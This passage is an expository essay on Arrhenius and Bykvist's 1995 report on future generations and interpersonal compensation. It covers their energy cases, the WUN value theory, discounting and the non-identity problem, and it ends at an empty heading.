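# Arrhenius and Bykvist's 1995 report on future generations, compensation between people and energy use

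## The 1995 report, its authors and its five energy cases

*Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations: Moral Aspects of Energy Use* (1995) is a book-length essay in moral philosophy by Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, funded by NUTEK, the Swedish agency for industrial and technical development. It addresses two problems that energy policy raises. The first is when, if ever, benefits to some people make up for the suffering of others. The second concerns people who do not exist yet, since the present generation's decisions will affect how well they live, who they are and how many of them there will be. Arrhenius and Bykvist try to build one theory for both problems, and they test it on five invented cases.

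An agency of this kind has some reason to fund such abstract work. In *Précis Population Ethics* (2017), Arrhenius suggests that the public first understood during the nuclear power debate of the 1970s how far into the future present actions can have effects. High-level radioactive waste must be isolated from people and nature for at least 100,000 years.

### How the report came about

Wlodek Rabinowicz, an Uppsala philosopher who moved to the chair of practical philosophy at Lund in 1995, supervised the project. He and Sven Danielsson ran a seminar in Uppsala that went through the drafts, and Erik Carlson, a member, found many flaws in early versions of the theory. In February 1994 Arrhenius and Bykvist presented parts of the chapter on compensation in Canberra, Melbourne and Brisbane. They thank Peter Singer and Yew-Kwang Ng for suggestions there, though they later strongly criticize Ng's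 principle for comparing populations. They presented parts of the chapter on future generations at the University of Toronto in May 1994 and May 1995, and to the Canadian Philosophical Association in Montreal in June 1995. NUTEK held its own seminar at Hässelby Castle in June 1994. Arrhenius and Bykvist signed the preface on the Baltic island of Öland in August 1995.

In 1995, Arrhenius had not yet earned either of his two doctorates, which Academia Europaea's *Gustaf Arrhenius* dates to 1999 (Toronto) and 2000 (Uppsala). Bykvist taught at Cambridge for a year and then at Oxford from 2001 to 2013. He later became professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and a research leader at the Institute for Futures Studies, also in Stockholm. Arrhenius has directed that institute since November 2014.

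There the two returned to these questions on a much larger scale. In 2017 the research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond granted SEK 40.93 million for *Climate ethics and future generations*, a programme that ran from 2018 to 2023. Arrhenius led it, with Bykvist and the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström as co-leaders. Its main question was what the present generation should do about climate change, given that its choices also determine who will exist and how many. This is close to the 1995 question, with climate in place of energy. The plan was to bring philosophers and social scientists together, to work out principles of value and justice between generations, and to find out when ordinary people will make sacrifices for those who come later.

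Arrhenius and Bykvist surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China for *How much do we value future generations*, written with the sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother and the philosopher Tim Campbell. Most respondents said they care about future people, but according to the programme's final report, many distrust policies meant to help future generations. The same four published *Governing for Future Generations* (2021), on how political trust shapes attitudes to climate and debt policy. Arrhenius and Bykvist also edited the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, which Philosophie.ch dates to 2022, with Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns. Arrhenius's publication list at the Institute for Futures Studies runs to 2025 and includes no paper with Bykvist after 2021. He wrote the 2025 article *Population ethics under risk* with H. Orri Stefánsson. Arrhenius and Bykvist are still listed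 as research leaders of the institute's theme on future generations.

### The five cases

The first case is a uranium mine. Radiation gives some people who live nearby cancer, which causes them great suffering, and their healthy neighbours fear getting it too. The power generated from the uranium goes to a far larger group of consumers, who would be well off without it and are slightly better off with it. There are so many of them that their small gains add up to more than the suffering around the mine. The question is whether these gains compensate for the losses.

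The second case involves displacement rather than cancer. A government wants to build a power station on land whose residents have traditions tied to the place and will leave only if forced. As in the first case, a great many people elsewhere each gain a little, and the total gains exceed the total losses. Arrhenius and Bykvist ask whether the government is justified in building. The two cases look alike at first, but when Arrhenius and Bykvist return to them, they add a difference that matters a great deal for their theory. The cancer ruins whole lives, while the displaced residents go on to have lives that are less good than before but still good on balance.

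In the third case, the people who lose out live in the future. High energy consumption creates welfare here and now, but may leave behind pollution, exhausted resources, global warming and nuclear waste. Whether the present generation may continue it depends partly on whether happiness and suffering in the remote future count for less than happiness and suffering today, so that a planner could discount them at a fixed percentage a year.

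The fourth case assumes that a person could not have come from any egg and sperm other than the pair they did come from. Suppose a new energy system brings new means of communication, so that people meet who would not otherwise have met and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Society has to choose between two systems, A and B. Future people under A would be much better off than future people under B, but those alive now would be marginally better off under B. Nobody in B's future population would have existed under A, so none of them can say that the choice of B made them worse off. The problem is whether choosing B can still be wrong when it benefits the living and seems to make no one worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

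In the last case, the overcrowded earth, a growing population uses up the planet's resources, which could lead to a world full of people whose lives are barely worth living. Society could instead steer towards a much smaller population of happy people. But the crowded world has so many inhabitants that it contains more happiness in total, so total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of welfare, have to say it is better. This is an instance of what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion.

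### Welfare as something to measure

All five stories involve claims about whether people are better or worse off, and by how much. Arrhenius and Bykvist try to say what such claims mean before building a theory on them.

Arrhenius and Bykvist consider three accounts of welfare: pleasure and displeasure, the satisfaction and frustration of preferences, and the possession of things such as friendship, knowledge and health that are good for people whether they want them or not. They adopt the first, hedonism, for convenience. The preference account is a family of theories that differ on questions such as whether to count malicious preferences, or preferences that the choice itself will bring about, and sorting these out would take a separate essay. The third account leaves open which goods belong on the list. Their argument is not supposed to depend on hedonism being true, and they do not claim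 that it is.

The basic unit is the *welfare moment*, an experience of at most a few seconds that belongs to one person at one time. A moment is positive if it is pleasurable, negative if it is unpleasurable and indifferent if it is neither. Numbers represent how pleasurable or unpleasurable moments are, with utility for positive moments and disutility for negative ones. For simplicity, every moment has the same length. The utility of a life is the sum over its moments, and a life is "satisfactory" if the sum is above zero and "unsatisfactory" if it is below zero. A life made up of moments at +3, +2 and −4 has a sum of +1, so it is satisfactory. If the last moment were −7, the sum would be −2. Arrhenius and Bykvist would call that *mixed* disutility, because the life still has positive moments. A life with no positive moments and a sum below zero has *pure* disutility.

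To add welfare in this way, Arrhenius and Bykvist need a ratio scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of experiences, so it doesn't generally show whether one pair of experiences contains more welfare than another pair. An interval scale also measures differences, but its zero is arbitrary. It allows any rescaling of the form *f(x) = ax + b*, with *a* positive, so adding 10 to every number can turn a moment at −4 into one at +6. On such a scale it makes no sense to call someone unhappy, only less happy than before. Yet judging whether many small benefits justify worsening one person's life requires knowing how badly off that person ends up. A ratio scale makes this possible because it allows only rescalings of the form *f(x) = ax*. These can change the unit, as when converting metres to feet, but they keep zero, and therefore the boundary between good and bad, fixed.

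Length is an imperfect comparison for welfare, because nothing has a negative length. Arrhenius and Bykvist instead imagine a world where some objects have no weight and others have *negative* weight. Adding a weightless object to a pile leaves its weight unchanged, and adding one with negative weight makes the pile lighter. Moments of pleasure, indifference and displeasure are supposed to combine into lives in the same way. If welfare obeys certain axioms, such as that the order of combination makes no difference, then a theorem of measurement theory guarantees that welfare can be measured on a ratio scale and added up. Arrhenius and Bykvist admit that this is a big "if" and do not argue that welfare obeys the axioms.

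Arrhenius and Bykvist insist that utilities are empirical facts, as lengths are, but it is not obvious what observation would show that a pleasure of +5 and a displeasure of −5 cancel out. If the test is whether someone would accept the displeasure for the sake of the pleasure, their answer may already include a view on how much suffering matters. A theory that then gives suffering extra weight could be counting the same thing twice.

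Comparing different people is harder still, and here Arrhenius and Bykvist settle for less than full precision. For example, one unit on Anna's scale might be worth between one and two units on Bo's, with no way to be more exact. If Bo gains 10 from a policy and Anna loses 4, the net result in Bo's units is between +6 and +2, a gain on any acceptable conversion. If Anna loses 6, the result is anywhere from +4 to −2. They suggest that one outcome is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every acceptable conversion, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. To those who think comparisons between people are hopeless, they reply that people compare their own possible futures even when the future self would be very different from the present one. If that is possible, comparing oneself with a similar stranger should be possible too.

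### From utility to value, and from value to action

Arrhenius and Bykvist distinguish utility from value. In this terminology, to say that the consumers' gains *outweigh* the suffering at the mine is to compare quantities of welfare. Whether the gains *compensate* for the suffering is a moral question, and someone can accept the first claim and deny the second. Total utilitarians don't separate the two questions, since they hold that a larger sum of welfare is a better outcome. Arrhenius and Bykvist's own theory, WUN, puts an upper limit on the value of happiness but none on the disvalue of suffering.

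Arrhenius and Bykvist assume that value depends only on welfare, so two possible worlds can differ in value only if they differ in some welfare moment. They know that this is controversial and don't defend it, but they think that people who also value other things can use the results. Sometimes two options differ only in welfare, and even when they differ in other ways, one has to assess welfare before weighing it against other values.

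Arrhenius and Bykvist move from value to action through act-consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. An act is right if no alternative has better consequences, and obligatory if its consequences are better than those of every alternative. If two acts tie for best, both are right and neither is obligatory. "Consequences" here means whole possible worlds, which share a past until the moment of choice. Each act leads to exactly one world, and the agent knows which. The theory itself therefore leaves out risk, which is a large simplification for an essay about nuclear power, though they promise to discuss chance briefly in the applications.

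Arrhenius and Bykvist follow Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in dividing choices into three kinds. In a *same-people choice*, the same individuals exist whatever one does, as in the cases of the mine and the power station. A *same-number choice* affects who exists but not how many people there are, as with the two energy systems. A *different-number choice* also affects the size of the population, as with the overcrowded earth. The case of present consumption fits less neatly. It is meant to isolate the passage of time, so it helps to imagine that the later people will exist in any event. In practice, as Arrhenius and Bykvist say, any major policy that affects future generations will probably affect who gets born, so most real choices about energy belong to the second or third kind.

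### Testing theories against cases

To test moral theories, Arrhenius and Bykvist collect cases about which they have firm, considered judgements, and they treat these judgements somewhat as a scientist treats data. If a theory gives the wrong answer in such a case, they presume that the theory is at fault. The judgements become *conditions of acceptability* that every candidate theory has to meet.

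Most of the cases are artificial, and Arrhenius and Bykvist take two objections to this seriously. The first is that some imagined situations are so far from experience that nobody can tell what they would be like, so intuitions about them are worthless. The second is that moral principles may only need to work in the actual world, with its natural laws and the kinds of creatures that live in it.

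Robert Nozick invented the "utility monster" in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that utilitarians would have to sacrifice the rest of humanity to it. Arrhenius and Bykvist describe its quality of life as millions of times higher than that of any real person. They say that nobody can imagine such a life, and that it could exist only if the laws of nature, including those of human nature, were different. Physicists do not have to explain what would happen under other laws, and Arrhenius and Bykvist see no reason to ask more of moral philosophers. They set the monster aside as a *factual* impossibility.

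Arrhenius and Bykvist consider a population of a hundred billion people with poor lives only *technically* impossible, because there are not enough resources for it today but an invention could change that. The lives are also easy to picture. Their example is the life of an unemployed person in Europe, which many readers will find too gloomy, though they allow anyone to substitute another. So they think theories must apply to huge populations too. The line between technical and factual impossibility is not sharp, and they are unsure on which side a thousand billion people on earth would fall. The closer a case comes to factual impossibility, the less they hold a bad result against a theory.

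This sensible rule matters for the whole argument because the best-known objection to total utilitarianism in population ethics depends on enormous populations. Arrhenius and Bykvist show that one can picture the lives in the crowded world, but not that one can grasp their number. A total utilitarian can reply that nobody can imagine a hundred billion dull lives, and that if the mind treats all very large numbers as much the same, intuitions about the crowded world could be nearly as unreliable as intuitions about the monster.

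The way Arrhenius and Bykvist state their conditions also creates some difficulty, because several refer to "any number" of people or losses of "any size", and numbers without a limit can exceed what the laws of nature allow. To guard against this, they rely on cases for which someone could tell a factually possible story. The story shows how a choice represented abstractly by numbers or blocks in a diagram could actually arise. They grant that such stories will seldom be likely. A realistic policy choice would involve so many people in so many different positions that no one would have a clear intuition about it.

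## When benefits to many can make up for suffering by a few

The mine and the power station are same-people choices, so they raise the question of compensation separately from the question of who will exist. Arrhenius and Bykvist start from the belief that unhappiness weighs more than happiness, which makes them negativists. They examine the negativist theories one by one, reject all but one kind, and build WUN from that kind.

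### The two Absurdities

Arrhenius and Bykvist think total utilitarianism goes wrong because it only adds up gains and losses. However terrible the suffering at the mine is, the gains to enough slightly happier consumers would exceed it. They call this the Interpersonal Absurdity. The losses can be of any number and size, and each makes a life unsatisfactory or more unsatisfactory. Enough gains to people who would have good lives anyway, however small each gain is, still compensate for them. A "good" life here is satisfactory and free of much severe suffering. Average utilitarianism has the same implication as long as the number of people stays the same.

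Excluding malicious pleasures from the sum doesn't solve the problem. It would remove the crowd's enjoyment of a gladiator fight, but it wouldn't affect the case of a scientist who can cure the common cold only through experiments that ruin the subject's life. The scientist means well and nobody enjoys the suffering, yet the benefits still outweigh it in the sum if enough people catch colds.

The Intrapersonal Absurdity is the same conclusion within one life. Suppose a medicine taken daily in childhood makes every moment of adulthood just noticeably happier, but causes so much pain that it ruins the whole childhood. The adult would have lived well without it. If the gains add up to more than the losses, total utilitarians have to recommend the medicine, but Arrhenius and Bykvist would refuse it.

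The objection to trade-offs within a life is less obvious than the verdict on the mine. The child who suffers becomes the adult who benefits, so nobody suffers for someone else's benefit. Critics such as John Rawls, who accuse utilitarianism of ignoring the distinction between persons, tend to see nothing strange in such trade-offs. Arrhenius and Bykvist reply that someone who cares about whole persons can also care how they fare at each time, and can refuse to sacrifice one stage of a life to another. They are right, but this shows only that the refusal is coherent. They concede that trade-offs between lives are arguably more troubling.

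A ban on trade-offs between people would be far too strong. One person's insect bite does not make a world bad if everyone else lives in bliss, and slightly more pain for one person can be justified if it spares many others horrendous suffering. Absolute prohibitions on acts such as torture run into a similar problem, because sometimes only a forbidden act will prevent a catastrophe. Defenders who allow exceptions in such cases still have to answer the original question of which benefits can compensate for which suffering.

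### Where the rival theories fail

Karl Popper suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that we should aim to minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. On this view, no amount of consumer pleasure could justify the mine. But small pains add up just as small pleasures do. If the scientist's experiment prevents enough colds, it reduces total suffering, so on Popper's view the scientist should ruin the subject's life.

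R. N. Smart raised a more famous objection in 1958. If only suffering counts, someone who could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly ought to do it, however happy the future would have been, because any human future contains some suffering. A negativist who measures welfare by preferences can answer that most people want to go on living. Arrhenius and Bykvist doubt that this is enough, because the dead may have no frustrated preferences, and even if they do, many small pains over a long future could outweigh that frustration. They also object that, under a theory that counts only suffering, a policy that makes someone happier without harming anyone is no improvement.

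Another option is to give absolute priority to the worst off. The rule *leximin* does this by comparing the worst-off person in each outcome, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. It rules out the mine, but also too much else. Between four people with lifetime utilities of (21, 21, 21, 21) and (20.9, 60, 60, 60), leximin selects the first outcome, although the one loser in the second has a satisfactory life and loses only 0.1. Leximin can even favour extinction. Suppose everyone has a lifetime utility of 10 if humanity ends today. If humanity continues, an old man feels a slight pain in his last minute and ends with 9.9, while everyone else reaches 30.

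Giving suffering a fixed extra weight, the most natural proposal, only raises the number of people who must benefit to make up for it. If one victim of the mine loses 150 and each consumer gains 0.1, then under total utilitarianism 1,501 consumers are enough to outweigh the loss. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, the number rises to 1,500,001, which is still only the population of a large city. A fixed weight also makes each mildly pleasant moment worth as much as the one before, so a long enough life of Parfit's "muzak and potatoes" would be better than any splendid life of ordinary length.

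### How WUN works

WUN avoids this by making each further bit of happiness count for less, so the total can never exceed a limit. The calculation has three steps.

In Arrhenius and Bykvist's account, as a happy moment becomes more pleasant, its value rises more and more slowly and approaches but never reaches a limit, *g*. The disvalue of an unhappy moment grows in proportion to its disutility and has no limit. They also allow a steeper function, which would give intense suffering even more weight.

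The second step gives the value of a life. It ranks the happy moments from the most valuable down and multiplies them by 1, α, α² and so on, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The unhappy moments keep their full weight:

*value of a life = (p₁ + αp₂ + α²p₃ + …) + the sum of all negative moment values*

No moment is worth more than *g*, and the series 1 + α + α² + … never exceeds 1/(1−α), so the positive part of a life stays below *g*/(1−α). Suppose α is 0.9 and a life contains three happy moments worth 10 each and one unhappy moment worth −28. These values add up to +2, but WUN gives the life a value of 10 + 9 + 8.1 − 28 = −0.9. A life with more happiness than unhappiness can therefore have negative value under WUN.

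The last step applies the second step's method to lives instead of moments. It ranks the lives with positive value, multiplies their values by 1, β, β² and so on, and adds the values of the negative lives at full weight. The total value of the positive lives in a population is then less than *g*/((1−α)(1−β)).

If the negative lives in a world add up to at least that much, no number of happy people can make the world good on the whole. Arrhenius and Bykvist call suffering on this scale *radical suffering*. Such worlds can still be better or worse than one another, since less suffering or more happiness is always an improvement. If the suffering is below the ceiling, happiness can compensate for it, so the insect bite does not stop paradise from being good on the whole.

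### The verdicts on the mine and the power station

If β is 0.999 and the mine's uranium adds 0.1 to the value of each consumer's life, the gains total less than 0.1/(1 − 0.999) = 100, however many consumers there are. A victim whose lifetime value falls from 0 to −150 loses more than this, so the consumers' gains cannot compensate for the loss.

Arrhenius and Bykvist reach the same conclusion with β at 0.99, which sets the ceiling at 100 times one consumer's gain. They imagine a couple of hundred cancer victims and nine million consumers. The victims' losses exceed the ceiling, so the consumers' gains cannot compensate for them. If the losses were below the ceiling, compensation would be possible, depending on how many people gained and lost. Arrhenius and Bykvist consider this flexibility reasonable because happiness counts for something.

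This dampening is severe, though they describe it as rather mild. The first 459 consumers in the ranking already account for 99 per cent of the ceiling, so the other nine million hardly matter. Even without cancer, the 200 victims' losses would exceed the ceiling if their lives were already bad and each lost slightly more than half of what one consumer gains. If β is instead 0.9999999, the nine million gains come to about 5.9 million times a single gain, and each victim has to lose nearly 30,000 times as much as a consumer gains before the losses outweigh the gains. Death from cancer may well be that bad, but the verdict then depends on how bad it is, rather than following almost automatically from the theory.

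The residents displaced by the power station still have satisfactory lives, so nobody suffers the kind of loss that WUN treats as special. Arrhenius and Bykvist conclude that enough small gains can compensate for the residents' losses, however large, and that the government may then build the station. They add that a larger total gain isn't enough, and that one would need to know the numbers and the distribution. They admit that the result is counterintuitive if the residents would be very frustrated for a long time while each winner gains only marginally.

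Their formula supports this conclusion only in part. If the consumers are happier than the residents, each additional consumer moves the residents further down the ranking, and the weight of the residents' losses approaches zero. Enough consumers can then compensate for any loss that leaves the residents above zero. But if the residents start out happier, the gains may never compensate, no matter how many consumers there are. For example, suppose β is 0.99, one resident's lifetime value falls from 100 to 1, and each consumer's rises from 50 to 50.1. As the number of consumers grows, the value of the population approaches 5,050 without the power station and 5,010 with it. It is hard to see why forced removal should be easier to justify when the people being moved were already less happy than the consumers.

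### Bad lives and open numbers

Arrhenius and Bykvist themselves raise what they see as the worst problem for WUN. A doctor in a refugee camp has to divide scarce medicine among *n* patients, all of whom have bad lives on the whole. If she gives it to one patient, who is hard to treat, everyone has a period of pain worth −6. If she gives it to all the others, they each have a period worth −5, but that one patient has a period worth −100. The totals are −6*n* and −5*n* − 95, so WUN ranks the second option higher once *n* exceeds 95. With 96 patients, the totals are −576 and −575, and under WUN it is better for one patient to suffer terribly so that each of the others gets slight relief.

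The ceiling doesn't help here because it applies only to happy lives. Among people whose lives are bad, WUN adds up the values much as total utilitarianism does. A steeper function for suffering would make the patient's agony count for more, but with enough other patients the result would be the same.

WUN can also allow one person's childhood to become hell in exchange for slight improvements in other people's lives, provided that the rest of that person's life is good enough to make up for it. Arrhenius and Bykvist suggest that a better theory would apply the same kind of dampening to periods of life. But if only periods counted, it would make no difference whether a later benefit went to the person who had suffered or to a stranger, and they find that too impersonal. They want to take both periods and whole lives into account but do not know how to combine them. They also cannot say whether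 a period should be a day, a month or something held together by psychological connections.

Arrhenius and Bykvist also leave α, β and *g* open, and the choice matters at least as much within a life as between lives. With α at 0.9, as in one of their examples, all the happiness in a life is worth less than ten moments at the ceiling. Ten moments of suffering, each as bad as a moment at the ceiling is good, would therefore cancel a lifetime of joy, even though they might last perhaps half a minute in all. To avoid this, α has to be extremely close to 1, or the theory has to start from longer stretches of life. But if it starts from whole lives, it no longer gives any grounds for objecting to the childhood medicine.

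Arrhenius and Bykvist defend this by arguing that a moral theory should not be more precise than the intuitions it tries to capture. That seems fair for borderline cases. But in the mine example, when β moved from 0.99 to 0.9999999, the loss each victim must suffer rose from about half a consumer's gain to nearly 30,000 times that gain, and many real disputes over energy would fall between those two figures.

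### The sequence argument

A more general objection applies to any limit on compensation. A slightly milder harm to a much larger group seems worse than a severe harm to one person, and a harm slightly milder than that to a still larger group seems worse again. If this holds at every step, and "worse than" is transitive, then a trivial harm to an enormous crowd is worse than the severe harm to one person. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, discusses this argument as an objection to giving extreme suffering absolute priority. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, examine a version within a single life, where the pains grow milder but last longer.

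WUN accepts the steps as long as they stay among bad lives, because it adds up negative values. It stops accepting them where lives cross zero. With β again at 0.999, if 1,000 people each fall from 0 to −0.1, the loss is 100. If billions of people each fall from 0.1 to 0 instead, the loss is still below 100, even though each person loses the same amount and the two groups are next to each other on the scale.

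Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value superiority*, call one good *weakly superior* to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. They prove that if this relation holds between the two ends of a finite sequence, it must also hold between some pair of neighbours. So one must either give up such limits or accept a break of this kind between things that differ only marginally. A defender of WUN can say that zero is at least a sensible place for the break, since it separates good lives from bad ones. But WUN's zero depends on *g* and α, which nobody has fixed, and it is not the point where happiness and unhappiness balance.

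Vinding offers a way to make the break less abrupt. If three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not, the sequence can run from a stubbed toe to one, two and three seconds of torture. Enough of each harm outweighs a single instance of the next, yet no number of stubbed toes outweighs the last. This defeats the argument if its steps concern only single instances, but not the stronger version, in which *any* number of harms is outweighed by enough slightly milder ones. The sequence does not meet that condition, because no number of stubbed toes outweighs three separate seconds of torture.

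Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, discuss the stronger version as an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. One premise is that for any population with good lives, some larger population with slightly lower welfare is better. The other is that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Parfit replied that neighbouring populations are only "imprecisely" equal in value. Since that relation is not transitive, the last population can still be worse than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, refine this idea. They suggest that each population is *almost better* than the one before, meaning that it ranks higher on nearly all, but not all, permissible rankings of the two, which would also explain why the steps are so tempting.

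Arrhenius and Stefánsson think this improves on Parfit but has a serious drawback. They construct another sequence that alternates two kinds of change. The first makes everybody better off and adds more people with good lives, and the second evens out the resulting inequality. To block the sequence, Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to let people reject the first kind of change because of the inequality. Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz would then have to deny, in some cases, that one population is better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is better off.

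That problem comes from comparing populations of different sizes, but Arrhenius and Bykvist raise a second worry that also applies to the mine. If all permissible rankings except one favour an option, it seems plausible that one ought to choose it. Suppose that at each step in the chain of harms, the milder harm to more people is "almost worse", meaning worse on nearly all permissible rankings. A planner who follows those rankings will choose the severer harm to fewer people every time. If what one ought to choose is itself transitive, the planner should open the mine.

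## Future people: discounting, and choices that change who is born

The victims of the uranium mine live at the same time as the consumers who gain from it, but nuclear waste may harm people centuries later. Some people see this delay as a further reason to accept the harm. Cost-benefit analysts commonly reduce the weight of later effects by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, and the report mentions 5 and 10 per cent as usual rates. Arrhenius and Bykvist reject this practice for welfare, using arguments they credit to Derek Parfit.

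### Discounting the future

Arrhenius and Bykvist don't object to discounting money. If prices rise, a hundred kronor will buy less in fifty years than it does today, so it makes sense to count the later sum for less. But a person in pain fifty years from now will be in just as much pain as someone today.

A yearly discount rate *r* compounds, so the weight of an effect *t* years away is divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. Parfit writes in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) that at a rate of 5 per cent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, and Arrhenius and Bykvist repeat the figure. It is too high, because one death now equals about 300 million deaths in 400 years at that rate, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion. The objection to discounting still holds, since hardly anyone would accept that one death now matters as much as 300 million later.

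Arrhenius and Bykvist closely follow Parfit's discussion of six arguments for a discount rate. One argument appeals to democracy: if most voters care less about the distant future, a government that ignores their preference may seem authoritarian. But this concerns whether a government may overrule its voters, who could still be wrong, just as a majority in favour of a war of aggression could be. Arrhenius and Bykvist add that future people have no vote on policies that affect them, which makes it doubtful how democratic such decisions are. Fairbrother (2024), in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, has since surveyed people in six countries about new institutions to represent future people.

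The other arguments appeal to things that often accompany distance in time, such as uncertainty. Someone may invent a remedy for radiation sickness within 400 years, and that possibility is a good reason to worry less about a leak then. But it only makes deaths from the leak less likely, and they would be just as bad if they happened. Uncertainty also doesn't grow at a steady rate. A waste canister is more likely to have leaked by the year 5000 than by next year.

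Another argument for discounting is that people can invest an early benefit and get more later. This doesn't apply to benefits that people simply enjoy, such as a beautiful landscape that an airport would destroy. Parfit also considers a policy that causes genetic deformities. If the government will pay each victim $100,000, and money earns 5 per cent a year, it needs to set aside only about $38,000 now for a victim in twenty years. Compensating later victims is therefore cheaper, but their deformities are no less bad, and the lower cost is irrelevant if nobody will pay the compensation.

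If future people are richer, extra money will probably do them less good, and benefiting people who are already well off may also seem less important. Both reasons depend on how well off people will be, and later generations have sometimes been poorer. Finally, people may give special weight to their own children, and perhaps somewhat less to their grandchildren. But it is hard to believe that the sixteenth generation should matter less than the fifteenth. Such ties also seem irrelevant to grave harms. The United States could not justify moving a nuclear test to the Indian Ocean by arguing that the fallout would then kill foreigners instead of Americans.

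The sixth argument is the most serious one from economics. Suppose a policy produces a benefit of 1 unit every year for ever. Without discounting, the total is infinite, so the policy would be worth any sacrifice today. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the whole series is worth only 20 units. Parfit replies that people who make this argument really believe there is a limit to what one generation owes to later ones, and should apply that limit directly. A discount rate can favour preventing a small catastrophe soon over a large one later, even when both require the same sacrifice and that sacrifice is not excessive.

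This reply is less useful to Arrhenius and Bykvist, because their act-consequentialism requires people to do whatever is best, however much they must sacrifice. WUN solves half the problem, since its ceiling gives an endless series of small gains to happy people a finite value. But it could still require any sacrifice to prevent an endless series of slight pains in lives that are already bad. One could also reply that humanity will not last for ever. With a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the expected value of the series is about 1,000 units. The chance of extinction therefore justifies a constant yearly discount rate, but a much lower one.

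### The verdict on present consumption

Arrhenius and Bykvist conclude that when happiness and suffering occur doesn't matter morally, and that trade-offs between generations work exactly like trade-offs between people alive today. They don't say outright whether high energy consumption is wrong. As with the mine and the power station, the answer depends largely on whether future people will have bad lives or only less good ones.

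Suppose again that β is 0.999 and that each present consumer gains 0.1, so that the gains total less than 100. If nuclear waste makes twenty already bad lives worse by 5 each, the gains cannot compensate for the losses, whether the victims live next year or in 50,000 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same losses would count for less than 0.006 in total if they occurred 200 years from now.

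However, this calculation puts everyone in a single population, whereas the formula in the last chapter of Arrhenius and Bykvist's 1995 report divides people into populations, each consisting roughly of contemporaries who interact. The formula dampens the value of the happy lives within each population. It then ranks the good populations and dampens their values in the same way, with a factor χ in place of β. If χ is 0.99, a loss of 100 in the 500th best population counts for less than 1, as long as that population stays good on the whole.

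This ranking depends on how well off each generation is, so it is not a discount for time. A generation in the far future that was better off than the present one would rank above it. But if present consumption makes later generations worse off than this one, they rank lower and their losses count for less. Trade-offs between generations therefore do not work exactly like trade-offs between contemporaries.

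### Choices that change who is born

The discussion so far assumes that the same future people will exist whatever the present generation does. This is unrealistic for a major policy, which would change who is born. The effect grows over time, because the children born under the policy meet different people. Arrhenius and Bykvist think that after several generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without the policy.

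Suppose the choice between the two energy systems, A and B, affects ten people now and ten later. Under A, the present people each have a welfare of 50 and the later people each have 80. Under B, the present people each have 51, and ten different later people each have 30. B seems clearly worse, yet nobody who exists under B would have been better off under A. Parfit (1983) discusses this non-identity problem in a companion to his essay on discounting, published in the same volume.

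Three claims conflict here: that B is worse, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that a good life is no worse for a person than never existing. Arrhenius and Bykvist give up the second claim, the person-affecting restriction.

The restriction is attractive because, if nobody loses by never being born, we need not fill the earth with barely happy people and make those already here worse off, as total utilitarianism can require. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up by saying that we should make people happy, not make happy people. In his theory, a possible child's happiness is no reason to create it, but its unhappiness is a reason not to. Adding people must not make those who will exist anyway worse off. Parents who can choose between two possible children should, other things being equal, have the happier one, though it is hard to see who would be worse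 off if they had the other.

Arrhenius and Bykvist test Narveson's theory on a case in which Adam and Eve can live alone or with a billion billion other people. The others would be almost as happy as Adam and Eve, who would be very slightly worse off than if they lived alone. The theory implies that they should live alone. It implies the same if Adam and Eve lose nothing and the billion billion others are exactly as happy as they are, but one additional person is slightly unhappy. Narveson accepts such results. He considers the choice between a small happy world and a large one a matter of taste, and finds it odd to think that America is happier than Canada because it has more people. But comparing two countries doesn't settle whether it would be good for more happy people to exist, and in the second version the theory rules out a billion billion happy lives because one person would be slightly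 unhappy.

Narveson's theory is also unclear when new people will exist whatever one does, as in the energy case. Arrhenius and Bykvist try two revisions. The first gives priority to people who will exist anyway, so it favours B, which gives the present people 51 instead of 50. It would still favour B if the later people under A lived in ecstasy. The second treats everyone alike when additions are unavoidable, so it can favour A, but it keeps Narveson's rule when additions are avoidable. In one example, a billion very happy people can stay as they are, add another billion equally happy people, or add a billion billion people with welfare close to zero while one existing person gains slightly. The second revision requires the last option, because it counts the existing person's gain but not the happiness of avoidable newcomers. Arrhenius and Bykvist consider this worse than the Repugnant Conclusion,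 since total welfare may even be lower than if the very happy billion had been added.

Jan Österberg, a member of the Uppsala seminar, proposed a subtler theory. It counts all unhappiness and all the happiness of people who exist in every alternative. Among the other happy people in each alternative, it counts only as many as there are in the alternative with the fewest, starting with the least happy. In the energy case both alternatives have ten such people, so all of them count and A wins by 1,300 to 810. Arrhenius and Bykvist do not mention this advantage over Narveson's theory. But the theory fails when numbers differ. If the choice is between five billion people at 50 and one other person at 51, it counts only one of the five billion, so it favours the single person. It also gives Adam and Eve no reason to have happy descendants.

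Parfit distinguished two further versions of the restriction. In the narrow version, an outcome is worse if it is worse for the people who exist in it. This leads to a contradiction if two outcomes contain entirely different people who all have bad lives, because each outcome is worse for its own people and so each is worse than the other. The wide version compares the total benefit that each outcome gives to its own people. If existence can benefit a person, the benefit of being created is all the welfare in that person's life, and adding up these benefits gives total utilitarianism again. If existence cannot be a benefit, the wide version becomes a vague form of Narveson's theory.

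### The verdict on the two energy systems

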